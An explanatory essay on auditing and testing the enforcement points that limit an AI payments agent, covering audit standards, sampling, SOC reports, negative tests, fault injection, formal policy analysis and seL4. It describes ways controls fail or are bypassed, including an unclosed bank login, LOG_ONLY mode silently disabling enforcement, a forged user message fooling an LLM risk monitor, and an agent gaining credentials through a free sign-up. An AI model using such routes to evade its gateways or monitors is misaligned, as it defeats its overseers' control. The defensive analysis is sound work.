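The invented company's enforcement point can work as its programmer intended even if a clerk releases held payments without reading them or pays suppliers through the old bank login. In either case, the auditor would be wrong to trust the payments. Before she checks fewer of them by hand, she needs evidence about the program, the people around it and the whole period she is auditing.

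Auditing standards set out what that evidence has to be. In the United States, they come from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which regulates the auditors of listed companies. Its main standard on this subject is *AS 2301*. Many other countries use the International Standards on Auditing (ISAs), which the International Auditing and Assurance Standards Board (IAASB) writes. ISA 330 covers much of the same material as AS 2301. The Financial Reporting Council (FRC), the British audit regulator, publishes the UK edition, *International Standard on Auditing (UK) 330* (2022).

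In August, the IAASB (2026) proposed changes to ISA 330 and two related standards, partly in response to new technology. The consultation page, *Strengthening the Risk-Based Audit Framework*, invites comments until 15 December 2026, and the IAASB's *Summary Work Plan 2024-2027* (2026) sets a target of late 2027 for the final text. Auditors will therefore work with the existing version for some time.

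### What reliance saves, and what it can't replace

An auditor can check a company's payments directly by tracing transfers back to their invoices, purchase orders and delivery records, which is called a substantive procedure. If she tests the company's control over payments and finds that it works, she might trace 40 transfers in the year instead of 200. The PCAOB's *AS 2201*, a standard for auditing internal controls, says that good evidence about controls ordinarily allows the auditor to do less work on the accounts.

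An auditor usually doesn't have to rely on a control. AS 2301 lets her ignore it and do all the checking directly, which is often cheaper in a small company. But direct checking may not be enough if the company creates, processes and stores its transactions only in electronic form. Somebody could alter an invoice, its order and its delivery record so that all three agree, and an auditor who compared them would find nothing wrong. When direct checking isn't enough, she must test the controls over those records.

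An auditor must do some direct checking however good the control is. The FRC requires it for every material class of transactions, partly because managers can override controls. Requirements are stricter for fraud risks, all of which the PCAOB classes as significant. For a significant risk, the auditor must examine individual items in a way that responds to the risk. Since forged invoices are a fraud risk, the auditor of the invented company would still trace some transfers to changed or newly added accounts, even if the enforcement point had passed every test.

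Direct checking can't replace testing the control either. Suppose she traces 200 transfers and finds them all correct. Both standards warn against concluding from this that the control works, because there may have been nothing for it to stop. If nobody sent a forged invoice that year, the payments would look the same with the enforcement point switched off. A wrong payment is much more informative, and the FRC treats a material error that the auditor finds as a strong sign of a significant weakness in the company's controls.

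### Design and operation

Design effectiveness means that a control would achieve its purpose if it ran as described, and operating effectiveness means that it did run that way. For both, AS 2301 also requires that whoever performs the control have the authority and competence to do so.

The invented company's controls could fail in design or in operation. Suppose the enforcement point checks an account number, and a second program then looks the number up again to build the bank order. The design is faulty because the program can run perfectly every day and still pay a thief who edits the record between the check and the second lookup. Suppose instead that the company requires a clerk to telephone the supplier before releasing a held payment, and he stops telephoning in March. The design may be sound, but the control has failed in operation.

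The auditor should assess a control's design before testing its operation, because even many successful tests of operation can't show that the control is well designed. The FRC therefore limits tests of operation to controls that the auditor has already found suitable.

To judge a control's design, the auditor can do a walkthrough, following one transaction from its origin until it appears in the company's financial records. The PCAOB expects her to use the same documents and systems as the staff and to question them at each important step. She might follow an invoice from the mailbox to the bank's ledger and ask the clerk what he does when the program is down on payday. If he says he uses the old login, she has learnt of a way around the program that she might not have found by reading its code. But a walkthrough follows the route that staff describe, so it can miss one that nobody remembers.

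A control has to work for the entire period in which the auditor relies on it. This is stricter than the requirement for a clean opinion on a company's internal controls, which under AS 2201 refers to a single date. Suppose the invented company disables the old login on 1 November and the auditor finds that the new arrangement works. She may be able to report that the controls were effective on 31 December, but she can't use that result to trace fewer of the transfers from January to October, when the old login was open.

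The rules in the enforcement point may also change during the year. If the finance director signs version 8 in August, raising the limit from €10,000 to €25,000, tests of version 7 provide little evidence about payments made afterwards. The FRC asks auditors to consider substantially different controls separately. An auditor who finishes her tests in September must also find out what has changed since then and decide how much more evidence she needs for the last three months of the year.

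### What each kind of test can show

The PCAOB ranks four kinds of test by how much evidence they ordinarily produce, from least to most: inquiry, observation, inspection of documents, and reperformance, in which the auditor carries out the control again herself. The table shows the tests applied to the invented company.

| Test | What the auditor does | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
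| Inquiry | Asks the programmer whether the program refuses payments above the limit | What the programmer believes | He may be mistaken, or lying |
| Observation | Watches the clerk review held payments for an hour | That he followed the procedure during that hour | He may take more care because she is there |
| Inspection | Reads the stored record of the refused €48,000 request | What the company recorded at the time | The record may be wrong or incomplete |
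| Reperformance | Applies the version 7 rules to the same request and compares the results | Whether the decision was right | It covers only the requests she chose |

Inquiry alone is never enough to conclude that a control works. Much of what companies publish about their AI agents is inquiry, since a security questionnaire records a supplier's answers.

People may perform a procedure differently when an auditor is watching, just as a model may behave differently when it recognises an evaluation. The PCAOB's *AS 1105*, on audit evidence, notes this weakness and adds that observation is evidence only for the moment when it takes place. As a partial remedy, AS 2301 requires some unpredictability in audits from year to year and suggests unannounced visits, changed dates and testing items that the auditor would not usually pick.

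The source of the evidence matters as well as the kind of test. Under AS 1105, evidence from a knowledgeable source outside the company is generally more reliable than evidence from inside it, and evidence the auditor obtains directly is better than evidence someone passes on to her. She should therefore get the list of transfers from the bank. If she has to use the company's own export, she needs to test either its accuracy and completeness or the controls over them. More evidence doesn't make up for poor quality. Ten thousand entries in which the enforcement point records its own success are hardly better than a hundred, because the same bug could have affected them all.

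A recent addition to AS 1105 covers electronic information that the company received from outside, which would include e-mailed invoices. It applies to financial years beginning on or after 15 December 2025 (PCAOB, 2025). The auditor has to understand where the information came from and how the company handled it. She also has to test either whether the company modified it or the controls over its handling. This protects her against staff who tamper with a genuine invoice, but gives little protection against a stranger's forgery, because the company may pass it on unaltered.

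An auditor may want to save time by using the company's own red-team report. AS 2201 allows auditors to use other people's work on internal controls, to an extent that depends on how competent and objective those people are. Competence doesn't make up for a lack of objectivity, or the reverse, so even an excellent report would be of little use to her if it came from the engineers who built the agent and whose bonus depends on its launch. She also has to do more of the work herself as the risk associated with the control increases.

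### What 25 clean tests establish

AS 1105 gives the auditor three ways to choose what to test: she can examine every item, pick specific items such as the largest or most suspicious, or take a sample. If she picks specific items, she can't project the results to the rest.

Sampling suits the clerk who reviews held payments. At 33 a month he completes 198 reviews in half a year. The auditor picks 25 of them at random, a common size in practice, and finds that he followed the procedure every time. By the zero-failure bound used for the agent's evaluation, the highest deviation rate compatible with this at 95% confidence is

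1 − 0.05^(1/25) = 11.3%

The clerk could have skipped the procedure in about one in nine reviews and still had a 5% chance of passing. With only 198 reviews in total, the exact bound is slightly lower, at about 20 reviews.

If one of the 25 reviews had shown a deviation, the bound would have been 17.6%. For a bound of 5%, the auditor needs 59 reviews without a deviation, and for 1% she needs 299. The clerk completed only 198 in the half-year, so the auditor could examine all of them and would not need a bound. The standards don't set a sample size. AS 2301 requires the auditor to consider how often the control runs, how long she relies on it, what rate of deviation she expects and what other evidence she has. The more she relies on the control, the more persuasive her evidence must be.

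The auditor may accept an upper bound of 11% because she doesn't need a perfect control. The PCAOB accepts that a control can have some deviations and still be effective, and the FRC lists staff changes, seasonal peaks and human error among the usual causes. An audit gives reasonable assurance that the accounts are free of material errors, meaning errors large enough to matter to people who use the accounts. In a company with sales of €300 million, one stolen payment of €9,600 is not material. It may still matter to the finance director, and it would disprove the claim that no transfer left without authority. An auditor's decision to rely on a control is therefore weaker support for that claim than it may sound.

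How the auditor tests each sampled review matters as much as how many she samples. By the earlier estimate, about 18 of the 198 held requests were improper, so a random sample of 25 would contain two or three of them on average. If she only checks that the clerk signed each review, a clerk who signs everything unread passes all 25. If she reperforms the reviews, she will catch him at the first improper payment he released, but there is about an 8% chance that her sample contains no improper requests. It would make sense to add every held request with a changed account number as a specific item, since the danger lies in those requests, and to report those results separately.

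She hardly needs to sample the transfers themselves. AS 1105 allows her to examine every item when a procedure can run automatically over all of them, and a short program could compare each transfer in the bank's ledger with the limits and approved accounts in force that day. That would remove the sampling error and find any transfer that broke those limits, including one made through the old login. Like the 200 correct transfers, it would not show that the enforcement point stops improper requests, because the transfers it refused never reached the ledger.

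### Why one test of a program can be enough

A program that compares a €48,000 request with a €10,000 limit gives the same answer every time, while a tired person may not. The FRC concludes that an auditor may not need to test an automated control more extensively as reliance grows, because she can expect it to work consistently until somebody changes the application. If the program refuses one request above the limit as designed, testing a second adds almost no evidence. She still has to test each condition separately, since a correct amount check is no evidence that the payee check works.

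Under what the PCAOB calls benchmarking, the auditor tests an automated control once to establish a baseline. In later years she may conclude, without repeating those tests, that the control still works if she verifies that it hasn't changed. The company's general controls over program changes, access to programs and computer operations must also be effective and continue to be tested.

The auditor's reliance depends mostly on those general controls. In the invented company, they would include a rule that a second person must approve any program change before it goes into service. If one programmer can alter the enforcement point alone, the baseline test shows only how the program behaved on the day of the test. He could raise the limit one evening, release a payment and restore the old version by morning, and an auditor who compared the January and December programs would find them identical.

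Changing the data a control uses can alter what the control does as much as changing its code. The PCAOB notes that an automated control may depend on files, tables and parameters, and gives the example of an interest calculation that needs a correct table of rates. The enforcement point depends on the supplier records in the same way, so the auditor has to examine who may edit them and how the company approves each edit.

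A baseline can also go out of date even if nobody has changed the control. AS 2201 describes a control that relies on a file containing only positive amounts and fails when the company starts to post credits. If the invented company began to pay suppliers in Japanese yen, a program that compares numbers without regard to currency would block a payment of ¥48,000, even though it is worth only a few hundred euros. With Kuwaiti dinars, each worth several euros, the same program would allow payments far above the limit.

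The standards differ on how long an auditor can rely on old evidence. The FRC allows auditors to use tests from earlier audits if the control hasn't changed, but requires a new test at least every third audit. If the control addresses a significant risk, the auditor has to test it in the current period. Since payment fraud is such a risk, an auditor who follows the FRC would test the enforcement point every year. Even then, she would need only a few cases for each check.

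If the auditor finds that the general controls are weak, she may still be able to rely on the control for part of the year. The FRC suggests finding out whether the risk became real. She could inspect the logs for unauthorised changes, provided the people who could change the program could not also change the logs. She could also look for another control that covers the same risk, such as a monthly comparison of payments with the bank statement by someone without access to the program.

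### Which parts of an agent qualify

The argument for testing a program only a few times depends on the program behaving consistently, so it doesn't apply to all software. A fixed rule at a gateway can qualify because it gives the same answer to the same request, its conditions fit on a page, and the company can show when it last changed. The payments agent does not qualify, because it can treat the same invoice differently from one run to the next.

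A developer could reduce this randomness by making the model always choose its most probable next word, but test results would still tell an auditor less about the model than about the rule. She can test the amount check just below and just above €10,000 and be confident about amounts further out, because she can read how the program compares numbers. She has no such reason to generalise from one invoice to the next with a model. Different wording, another language or a line of hidden text can change the model's answer, and nobody can list all the conditions she would have to test.

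A model that judges other models' tool calls has the same limitation, even if the company calls it a control and installs it at the enforcement point. The auditor could sample its judgements, as she does the clerk's, to get an upper bound on its error rate for that period's requests. But, like the agent's own failure rate, the bound would be weak evidence of how the model would perform against a determined attacker, and it would not apply to the model's next version.

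Some designs combine a language model with ordinary software. In Progent, the model drafts a policy for each task and the software enforces it. The auditor could rely on the software after testing it a few times, provided that changes to it are well controlled. Because the model writes a new policy for every task, she would also need to test a sample of the policies or confirm that each one stayed within limits a person had approved. In CaMeL, she could treat the interpreter and the company's written policies the way she treats Progent's software, and would have no reason to rely on the model that reads the invoices.

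The invented company has a practical reason to put as much of its declared authority as it can into fixed rules. For every condition it leaves to a model or a clerk, the auditor must run dozens of tests each year and can draw only a weaker conclusion. A few conditions, such as whether an unusual order makes business sense, will still be left to a model or a clerk, and for those she can fall back on tracing the payments themselves.

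### SOC reports on an outside supplier

The invented company might rent its enforcement point from a software firm. Its auditor can't easily test a program on someone else's servers, and the firm won't want a visit from every customer's auditor. The firm usually hires one auditor instead, whose report all the customers can read. The American Institute of Certified Public Accountants calls this kind of report a SOC report, short for System and Organization Controls. SOC 1 covers controls that matter to customers' financial accounts. SOC 2 covers security and, if the firm chooses, availability, processing integrity, confidentiality and privacy.

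SOC 1 and SOC 2 reports both come in two types. A Type 1 report gives an opinion on whether the firm described its controls fairly and designed them suitably, as of one date. A Type 2 report also covers whether the controls operated effectively over a period, often six or twelve months, and lists the auditor's tests with their results. AS 2201 uses older names for the two types in reports on financial controls. The PCAOB says that a report without tests of operation, such as a Type 1, "does not provide evidence of operating effectiveness".

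Even with a Type 2 report, the PCAOB tells auditors to check the period it covers, the applications and controls within its scope, and the results. Suppose the software firm's report covers January to September and the invented company's year ends in December, leaving the last three months uncovered. The auditor would have to ask about changes since September and might need further tests, depending on how important the service is. Firms often offer a letter stating that nothing significant has changed, but it counts only as an answer to an inquiry.

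The results may include exceptions, which are cases where a control did not run as described. For example, the firm's auditor might find that 2 of 25 departing employees kept their access for three weeks. The overall opinion can still be favourable, so a customer who reads only the first pages would miss the exception. It might be serious for the invented company, because a former employee with access could have changed the program that checks its payments.

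The report may also exclude subcontractors. The software firm probably runs its service on another company's computers, and may send requests to a model that a third company hosts. If the report excludes these companies, it describes what the firm expects of them but contains no tests of their controls. The auditor then needs the subcontractors' own reports, which may exclude further subcontractors.

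Finally, the firm can leave some duties to its customers. A report might state that the controls achieve their purpose only if each customer keeps its list of approved suppliers correct and removes access for staff who leave. The PCAOB requires the auditor to evaluate whether the company does these things. No report on the software firm could cover the old bank login, because the login belongs to the invented company and doesn't involve the firm's service.

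A SOC 2 report also serves a different purpose from an audit of the accounts. It may establish that the firm protects its servers well without testing whether the payment limit works. The auditor would find a SOC 1 Type 2 report much more useful if it listed the limit, the payee check and the controls over program changes.

### What the EU AI Act, ISO/IEC 42001 and AS 2201 ask for

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has placed duties on providers of general-purpose models, such as the language model inside the payments agent. These providers must keep technical documentation that includes how they tested the model and what the results were, though some open-source models are exempt. Providers of the most capable models, which the Act describes as posing systemic risk, must also evaluate those models with state-of-the-art methods, conduct and document adversarial testing, report serious incidents,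 and protect the models against theft and tampering.

These duties fall on the developer and produce model evaluations and red-team results. The developer does not know about the invented company's payment limit or the login on its server. A developer could comply fully while a customer's agent paid out money without any check.

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, describes a management system for AI: the policies, responsibilities, risk assessments, internal audits and reviews through which an organisation runs its AI work. An outside body can certify that the organisation meets the standard. A certificate is evidence that somebody in the organisation has the job of noticing problems like the old login. The certifier might look at how the organisation approves changes to its agents, but doesn't have to test whether the control blocks a forbidden payment request. The certificate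 covers only the activities within its stated scope.

Accounting rules that predate AI agents are the closest match to the claim about bank transfers. AS 2201 defines internal control to include reasonable assurance that a company spends money only as its managers and directors have authorised, and that it prevents or promptly detects unauthorised use of assets that could materially affect its accounts. Where US law requires an audit of these controls, the audit covers an agent's payment gateway if the payments are large enough to be material. The auditor then has to obtain evidence about the gateway's design and operation, even if no one in the company considers it an AI safeguard.

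| Source | Model tests | Adversarial tests | Evidence about controls over actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, most capable general-purpose models | Yes, from the developer | Yes, from the developer | Only for the security of the model itself |
| ISO/IEC 42001 | As the organisation's own risk assessment requires | As the organisation's own risk assessment requires | Evidence of a management process; no set test of a particular control |
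| PCAOB, *AS 2201* | No | No | Yes, for controls that could affect the accounts materially |

An AI agent that deletes customer records or sends out private files may never affect a company's financial statements enough to fall under AS 2201. A company that wants comparable evidence about those actions would have to commission it. It could use the auditor's method by naming the protected action, examining the control's design, and testing the control's operation for as long as it plans to rely on it.

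## Testing and proving that a control refuses what it should

The finance director of the invented company wants to tell the auditor that no transfer could have left the bank without authority between 1 January and 30 June. Nobody can test that statement directly, because it also covers transfers that never happened. The company has to split it into smaller claims and find evidence for each one.

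### Five claims in place of one

Let *L* be the transfers that can leave the company's account, *G* the transfers that can leave through the gateway (the company's enforcement point), and *A* the transfers that the declared authority covers. The director's statement is then

*L* ⊆ *A*

and it follows from two others:

*L* ⊆ *G* and *G* ⊆ *A*

The condition *L* ⊆ *G* means money can leave only through the gateway. For this to hold, the company must know every route to the bank, and each route must either pass through the gateway or be shut. The condition *G* ⊆ *A* means the gateway releases only authorised transfers. For this to hold, the gateway's rule must be correct, the agent must be unable to change the rule or the program that applies it, and the gateway must refuse the transfer if anything fails.

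| Claim | How to test it | Finding in the invented company |
|---|---|---|
| Every route is known | Ask the bank for every login, file channel and software connection that can move money | Three routes: the gateway, a staff web session and a batch upload |
| Every route is checked | Attempt the same forbidden transfer by each route | The gateway refuses it; the bank pays it by the other two |
| The rule is right | Compare the rule with the signed statement for all possible requests | The limits agree |
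| The agent can't alter the rule or the checker | Try to change rules, records and settings with the agent's own credentials | The rules are locked, but the agent's server can change the gateway's settings |
| Failure means refusal | Break each part that the check depends on | An outage stops all payments; a missing field lets one through |

The claim that every route is known is the hardest to support, because no test of a known route can reveal an unknown one. It helps to start from the bank instead of the agent, because the bank can list every way to move money out of the account. The staff web session on that list uses the old login whose password is still on the agent's server, and the batch upload is the folder of payment files that the bank collects every night. The company can cancel the login and have the bank accept only files the gateway has signed. The list leaves out company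 cards and accounts at other banks, so somebody has to ask the finance staff about those.

### Tests in which nothing should happen

A negative test attempts a forbidden action and passes only if the protected system did not change. Rasa, which makes software for building conversational agents, recommends such tests in a guide for people who approve an agent's permissions. The reviewer asks for one allowed and one denied case of each action and checks the system's own record instead of the agent's account. For a fictional AI travel agent, the denied cases include a booking that belongs to another customer, an expired authorisation, and a request that changes after the customer has confirmed it. Rasa also warns that a broad tool name such as "update_customer" can hide several permissions, each of which needs its own test.

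For the payment limit, the invented company's tester could proceed as follows, using a test account at the bank:

1. She reads the balance, the latest entries and the pending orders from the bank.
2. With the agent's credential, she requests €10,001 for an approved supplier, to the correct account.
3. She waits until the bank has collected the nightly file.
4. She reads the bank's records again. The test passes only if they are the same as before.
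5. She repeats the request for €9,999, which should go through.

Without the last step, a broken connection to the bank would look like a working control. The two requests differ only in the amount, so if the bank pays one and not the other, the limit is almost certainly the reason. *Trust Is Not a Score* (Zabolotnii, 2026) describes a similarly misleading test. A simple checker refused files that secretly linked to a forbidden folder, but only because the test program had written their paths in a form that a real tool call would never use. When the paths were corrected, the checker let them all through.

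The wait matters most for the batch upload, because the bank doesn't pay uploaded files until that night. A tester who put a forbidden payment file in the folder and checked the ledger ten minutes later would record a pass, even though the payment would still go through.

Tests at a test bank do not check how the company has configured its live account. To test the live account, the tester can try to send €1 to another account that the company owns but has not approved as a supplier's. If the control fails and the payment goes through, the company still has the money.

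### Decisions that nobody enforces

The gateway's own log can't replace the bank's records. Amazon Web Services (AWS) sells a gateway for agents as part of its AgentCore product. According to AWS's *Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore is now generally available* (2026), the gateway intercepts an agent's tool calls and checks each one against stored policies before allowing or denying it.

AWS's *Test a policy in LOG_ONLY mode* describes a setting in which the gateway evaluates every request and records a decision but does not act on it. Customers can use this mode to see what a new policy would have blocked. They can apply it to one policy or to the whole policy engine. When it applies to the whole engine, even active policies cannot stop a call. Every call that the log records as denied may therefore have gone through.

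The mode is a setting of the gateway, not part of any policy, so anyone with permission to update the gateway can switch enforcement off without editing a rule. The test of whether the agent can alter the checker therefore has to include settings. In the invented company, the agent's server has this permission because a programmer once used the server to install the software, and nobody withdrew the permission.

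Policy changes in AgentCore take a few seconds to apply, so a tester who tries a rule immediately after activating it may be testing the old policy.

### Breaking parts on purpose

Fault injection means deliberately breaking part of a system to see how the rest behaves. The company's testers might stop the supplier database, fill the disk so that the gateway can't store a decision record, or set the clock back. If the clock were three days slow on 2 January, the director's expired statement would look current. After each fault, the testers send a request and read the bank's ledger, as in a negative test. They should also cut the connection just after the gateway has sent a valid payment. The correct result is exactly one transfer, even after the gateway recovers and tries again.

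A small gap in the data can be more dangerous than a complete outage, which is easy to plan for. AgentCore uses Cedar, an open-source language from AWS for writing access rules that permit or forbid actions. According to *How We Built Cedar* (2024), a rule that produces an error during evaluation has no effect on the final decision. If missing data causes an error in a rule that forbids an action, that rule won't block the action.

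Suppose the invented company has one rule that permits transfers of up to €10,000 to approved suppliers, and another that forbids transfers to any supplier on fraud hold. If a new supplier's record has no field for the hold, the forbidding rule fails with an error, Cedar ignores that rule, and the permitting rule allows the payment.

Cedar's validator can find such errors in advance if the company supplies a schema, which describes the fields in each kind of record. But a programmer could satisfy the validator by changing the rule to "forbid if the field exists and the supplier is on hold", and the payment would still go out when the field is missing. It is safer to put the condition in the permitting rule, so that it allows a transfer only if the field exists and shows no hold. Then, if the field is missing, Cedar refuses the transfer because no rule permits it.

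### Forbidden cases from someone who has not seen the control

All these tests depend on somebody thinking of the forbidden case, and the people who built a control tend to think of the cases they built it for. Zabolotnii's study measures how much difference this makes, though for a coding agent rather than for payments.

In that study, an agent proposes changes to files and a gate decides whether they go ahead. The gate follows what Zabolotnii calls a Runtime Assurance Contract, in which an action must pass every mandatory check and an unknown result counts as a failure. Its detectors look for files outside the agent's permitted area, passwords and access keys, and changes that disable software tests. The gate must block the first two kinds of change and require a person's review for the third.

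Zabolotnii wrote 174 test cases, half of them harmless and half containing a planted fault. The study calls the faulty cases injections, but they are not prompt injections. Of the 87 injections, 63 required a block, and the gate admitted none of them. The other 24 required review, and the gate admitted 7. After a change to the guard, it admitted none of the 24 in a retest on the same cases that had exposed the problem. These figures come from the corrected version of October 2026. An earlier version reported 280 cases, but an internal review found that most were near copies.

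OpenAI's coding agent Codex, running GPT-5.5, then wrote 124 further cases. It received the declared policy and a public description of the three gates, but had no access to the gate itself, the earlier cases or any results. The gate admitted 35 of the 79 injections (44%) in this blind set and refused 1 of the 45 harmless changes.

| Why the gate admitted the case | Cases |
|---|---|
| The test program had not created a file link that the case needed | 2 |
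| The password was an obvious placeholder, which the scanner ignores by design | 11 |
| The change weakened a test from inside, which a separate check is meant to catch | 6 |
| The detectors missed something within their own contract | 16 |

The last group contains one disguised file path, seven passwords or keys (some inside web addresses or split over several lines), and eight ways of switching off tests. Leaving out the 17 placeholders and weakened tests gives 16 of 62, or 26% (95% confidence interval 17% to 38%). That is a fair measure of whether the detectors met their contract. A company with no other check would also count the six weakened tests, for a figure of 22 of 68, or 32%.

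The gate admitted none of the 87 injections, which gives a bound of 3.4% under the zero-failure method from the earlier sections. That bound would apply only if the 87 cases were a random sample of the faults the gate will encounter. But they were faults the gate's author had thought of, and the guard had been changed to catch some of them.

The invented company can copy the blind test with little effort by having someone who has read the director's signed statement, but not the gateway's code, write 50 forbidden payments. These might include a payment in yen, one to an account number with a space in it, or one for an invoice that the company has already paid under a slightly different number.

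### A missing detector and the rule that combines the others

Combining a control's signals can still leave it missing most of the cases it should block. Zabolotnii also tested a weighted score, which adds up the weights of any alarms raised and blocks the action if the total reaches a threshold. A vendor's documentation had suggested weights of 0.45, 0.30 and 0.25 for three signals and a threshold of 0.6. A single alarm can never reach that threshold, and 56 of the 63 injections that should have been blocked got through.

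For detectors that either raise an alarm or don't, Zabolotnii proves when the two rules agree. If each detector is the only one to fire in at least one case, the score makes the same decision as the gate on every case exactly when

0 < threshold ≤ smallest weight

because then any single alarm is enough to block. A score with a threshold of 0.25 or less did match the gate case for case. It also admitted the same 35 injections in the blind set.

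The reason holds for any way of combining detectors. Let *d*(*x*) be the list of alarms that a change *x* sets off, and let the decision rule be any function *f* of that list. If a harmful change *x* and a harmless change *y* both set off no alarm, then *d*(*x*) = *d*(*y*), and so

*f*(*d*(*x*)) = *f*(*d*(*y*))

The rule can only admit both changes or refuse both, and refusing both would stop almost all legitimate work. A human reviewer who sees only the list of alarms can't tell the two changes apart either. Someone has to build the missing detector or show the reviewer the change itself.

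A detector may also fail if the attacker writes part of its input. Zabolotnii cites a research system in which a language model scored every tool call for risk from 0 to 10, and any call scoring 3 or more had to wait for human review. When the researchers forged a user message, the average score for one harmful action fell from 8.1 to 3.7, and in 12 of 30 runs the score was too low to trigger review.

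The study has serious limits. All its cases are synthetic and concern one kind of work, and Zabolotnii wrote the gate, defined what it should catch and published the ruling on which misses count. The gate is private, so outsiders cannot repeat the main tests. The 26% therefore does not estimate how often other controls fail. There is also no evidence that the contract beats an ordinary well-built control. In a further test with 72 simulated decisions about merging code, the contract and a separately written conventional program with the same policy both made every decision correctly, as judged by two language models. The gap between results on the author's cases and the blind ones is more likely to carry over to other systems, because it does not depend on anything unusual about this gate.

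### Checking a rule against every possible request

Tests cover only the requests that somebody tries. If a rule is written in a sufficiently restricted language, software can check it against all possible requests at once. *Semantic-based Automated Reasoning for AWS Access Policies using SMT* (Backes, Bolignano and colleagues) describes Zelkova, a tool that AWS built to do this. Zelkova translates access policies into logical formulas and uses an SMT solver, as Progent does, to decide whether one policy permits anything that another does not. A customer can specify the most that anyone should be able to do, and Zelkova either confirms that the real policy stays within that limit or produces a request that the policy permits but the limit does not.

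In the Zelkova example, two policies are compared for a university's folder of course files. Under policy *X*, students may read the exam, and teaching assistants may read the exam and the answers. Under policy *Y*, everybody may read everything in the folder, except that students may not read the answers. A tester who tried both files as a student and as an assistant would get the same four results from each policy. Zelkova finds that *Y* permits more than *X*, because *Y* also lets people who are neither students nor teaching assistants read the answers.

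Cutler, Disselkoen and colleagues (2024), in *Cedar*, designed their language so that this kind of analysis can always reach an answer, and so that every violation it reports is a real one. They used Lean, a program that checks mathematical proofs, to establish basic properties of Cedar's design:

- If any forbidding rule applies to a request, Cedar refuses it.
- If no permitting rule applies, Cedar refuses it.
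- If Cedar allows a request, some permitting rule applied.

The fraud-hold failure can occur even when these properties hold, because a forbidding rule that ends in an error does not count as applying. The proofs are also about a model of Cedar, not the program that makes decisions in practice. The developers run the model and the program on many random inputs and compare the results, which had uncovered nearly two dozen bugs by 2024. This testing is strong evidence that the program matches the model, but it is not proof. In 2024, the proof that Cedar's translation into formulas is correct existed only on paper, but AWS's *Introducing Cedar Analysis* reports that Lean has since checked it.

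The analysis is most useful when somebody edits a rule. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* gives the example of a bulk discount that excludes limited-edition products. An editor adds a condition so that the exclusion applies only to orders of more than 200 items. The new rule is longer and looks stricter, but it gives an order for 73 limited-edition items the discount that the old rule refused. The analysis marks the new version as more permissive. In the invented company, it would also mark the draft version 8 of the payment rules as more permissive, so the finance director would know that signing it expands the agent's authority. She would still have to decide whether €25,000 is a sensible limit.

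The AWS tool compares policies with other policies and finds contradictions within them. It can check an intention only if someone has correctly written it as a policy, so AWS's promise of "mathematical certainty that their policies will behave as intended" is too strong.

The analysis also assumes that the fields of each request are accurate. In one of AWS's examples, the customer's status comes from a signed token that the model can't change, while the size of the order comes from the model's tool call. Suppose the invented company's rule permits a transfer only if a field named `invoice_matched` is true. An analysis could prove that no transfer passes without it, but the rule still wouldn't protect the company if the agent fills in that field itself. The gateway has to look up the match in the company's records. It also has to supply the day's running total, because Cedar doesn't keep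 one. If the gateway has miscounted, even a rule that is correct for every possible total will make wrong decisions.

Even with correct fields, this kind of proof supports only *G* ⊆ *A*. Enforcement is limited to traffic that passes through the gateway, according to the same AWS article that describes the gateway as a checkpoint the model can't circumvent. A payment file in the nightly folder never becomes a request to Cedar, so the analysis of "all possible requests" doesn't cover it, and *G* ⊆ *A* would remain true even if the bank paid a thief from that folder.

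### Proving that the agent can't reach the checker

If the agent and the gateway run on the same computer, the operating system has to keep the agent from overwriting the gateway's memory. seL4 is a small operating-system kernel, the core program that controls access to memory and devices. *seL4 Enforces Integrity*, by Sewell, Winwood and colleagues, proves that two properties hold for the kernel's C code, with a computer checking every step. The proof took about ten person-months and is 10,500 lines long.

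A policy in this work is a diagram of the system's components, with arrows showing the rights each has over the others. Integrity means that whenever the kernel acts for a component, it changes only what the diagram allows that component to change. Authority confinement means that components can't gain rights beyond those in the diagram. If the diagram gives the agent no right to write to the gateway's memory, the agent can't change that memory, and nobody has to read the agent's code to know this.

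Both theorems require that the running component not have full control over a different component. If one component can pass rights to another, the policy has to treat the two as one. The theorems also require the rights that exist at startup to lie within the diagram, and Sewell and colleagues left certifying that initial set-up to later work.

One example is a device that connects a terminal to one of two secret networks at a time. A router built on Linux, with millions of lines of code that nobody could verify, carries the traffic. When the user switches networks, a small manager program removes the old router and starts a fresh one. The theorems limit what the router can do, but they do not apply while the manager runs, because the manager has enough rights to connect anything to anything. Somebody has to verify the manager separately. In the invented company, the program that installs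 new versions of the payment rules would also need separate verification.

seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* lists what else has to be true. The hardware must work as the model predicts. About 340 lines of assembly code on ARM processors and 1,200 lines of start-up code must be correct, although the proofs don't cover them. Some devices, such as network cards, can write to memory without going through the processor, and the proofs assume that none of them overwrites the kernel. Such a device would be a bypass path in hardware. The list is short enough for engineers to examine every item on it, which they could never do for an ordinary operating system, and this is a large part of the proof's practical value.

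The theorems cover only the components in the diagram, which omits the bank and a clerk's laptop with the old bank login. Even a perfect proof that the agent can't tamper with the gateway therefore does not help establish that *L* ⊆ *G*.

### Authority that the agent acquires while it works

So far only a person could change the list of routes, but an agent that can open accounts or obtain credentials may also add to it. Suppose the invented agent may spend €20 a month on software and signs up for the free plan of an invoicing service. The plan includes an access key that can start payments from any bank account linked to the service, and a clerk has already linked the company's account. Signing up cost nothing and broke no limit, but it created a fourth route to the bank.

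Zhu and Wang (2026), in *Runtime Authorization for Resources Acquired by AI Agents*, point out that approving a purchase doesn't settle what the purchased thing may do. In their example, a task is allowed to spend $20 on one isolated computer with read-only access. The price, order, payment and delivery are all correct, but the computer arrives with an administrator's credential. A monitor that reads only the purchase records can't catch this, because two purchases can have identical records and give the agent different access. This is another case of a missing detector, and limits on the price or number of purchases can't make up for it.

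Money is a poor measure of authority in other ways too. An agent allowed only one helper could register four free ones under different names. After a purchase is refunded, the credential that came with it may still work.

Zhu and Wang's remedy separates receiving a resource from being able to use it. Whatever the provider returns goes into quarantine first. A program then finds out from the provider what the resource can actually do, and activates it only if the current authority covers all of that. The agent receives a reference, never the raw credential, and each use of the reference goes through a broker that checks the authority again. Cloud companies already do something similar in places. AWS, for instance, requires one permission to start a server and another to give that server an identity with its own rights.

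In tests, the design accepted all 20 harmless sequences of events and rejected all 40 unsafe ones. In a trial with real software containers, none of 16 unsafe attempts led to an unauthorised start. The researchers also crashed the system at 15 points during activation and 5 during use, a form of the fault injection described above. But they chose all these cases themselves, and Zabolotnii's blind set gives reason to expect worse results on cases chosen by someone else.

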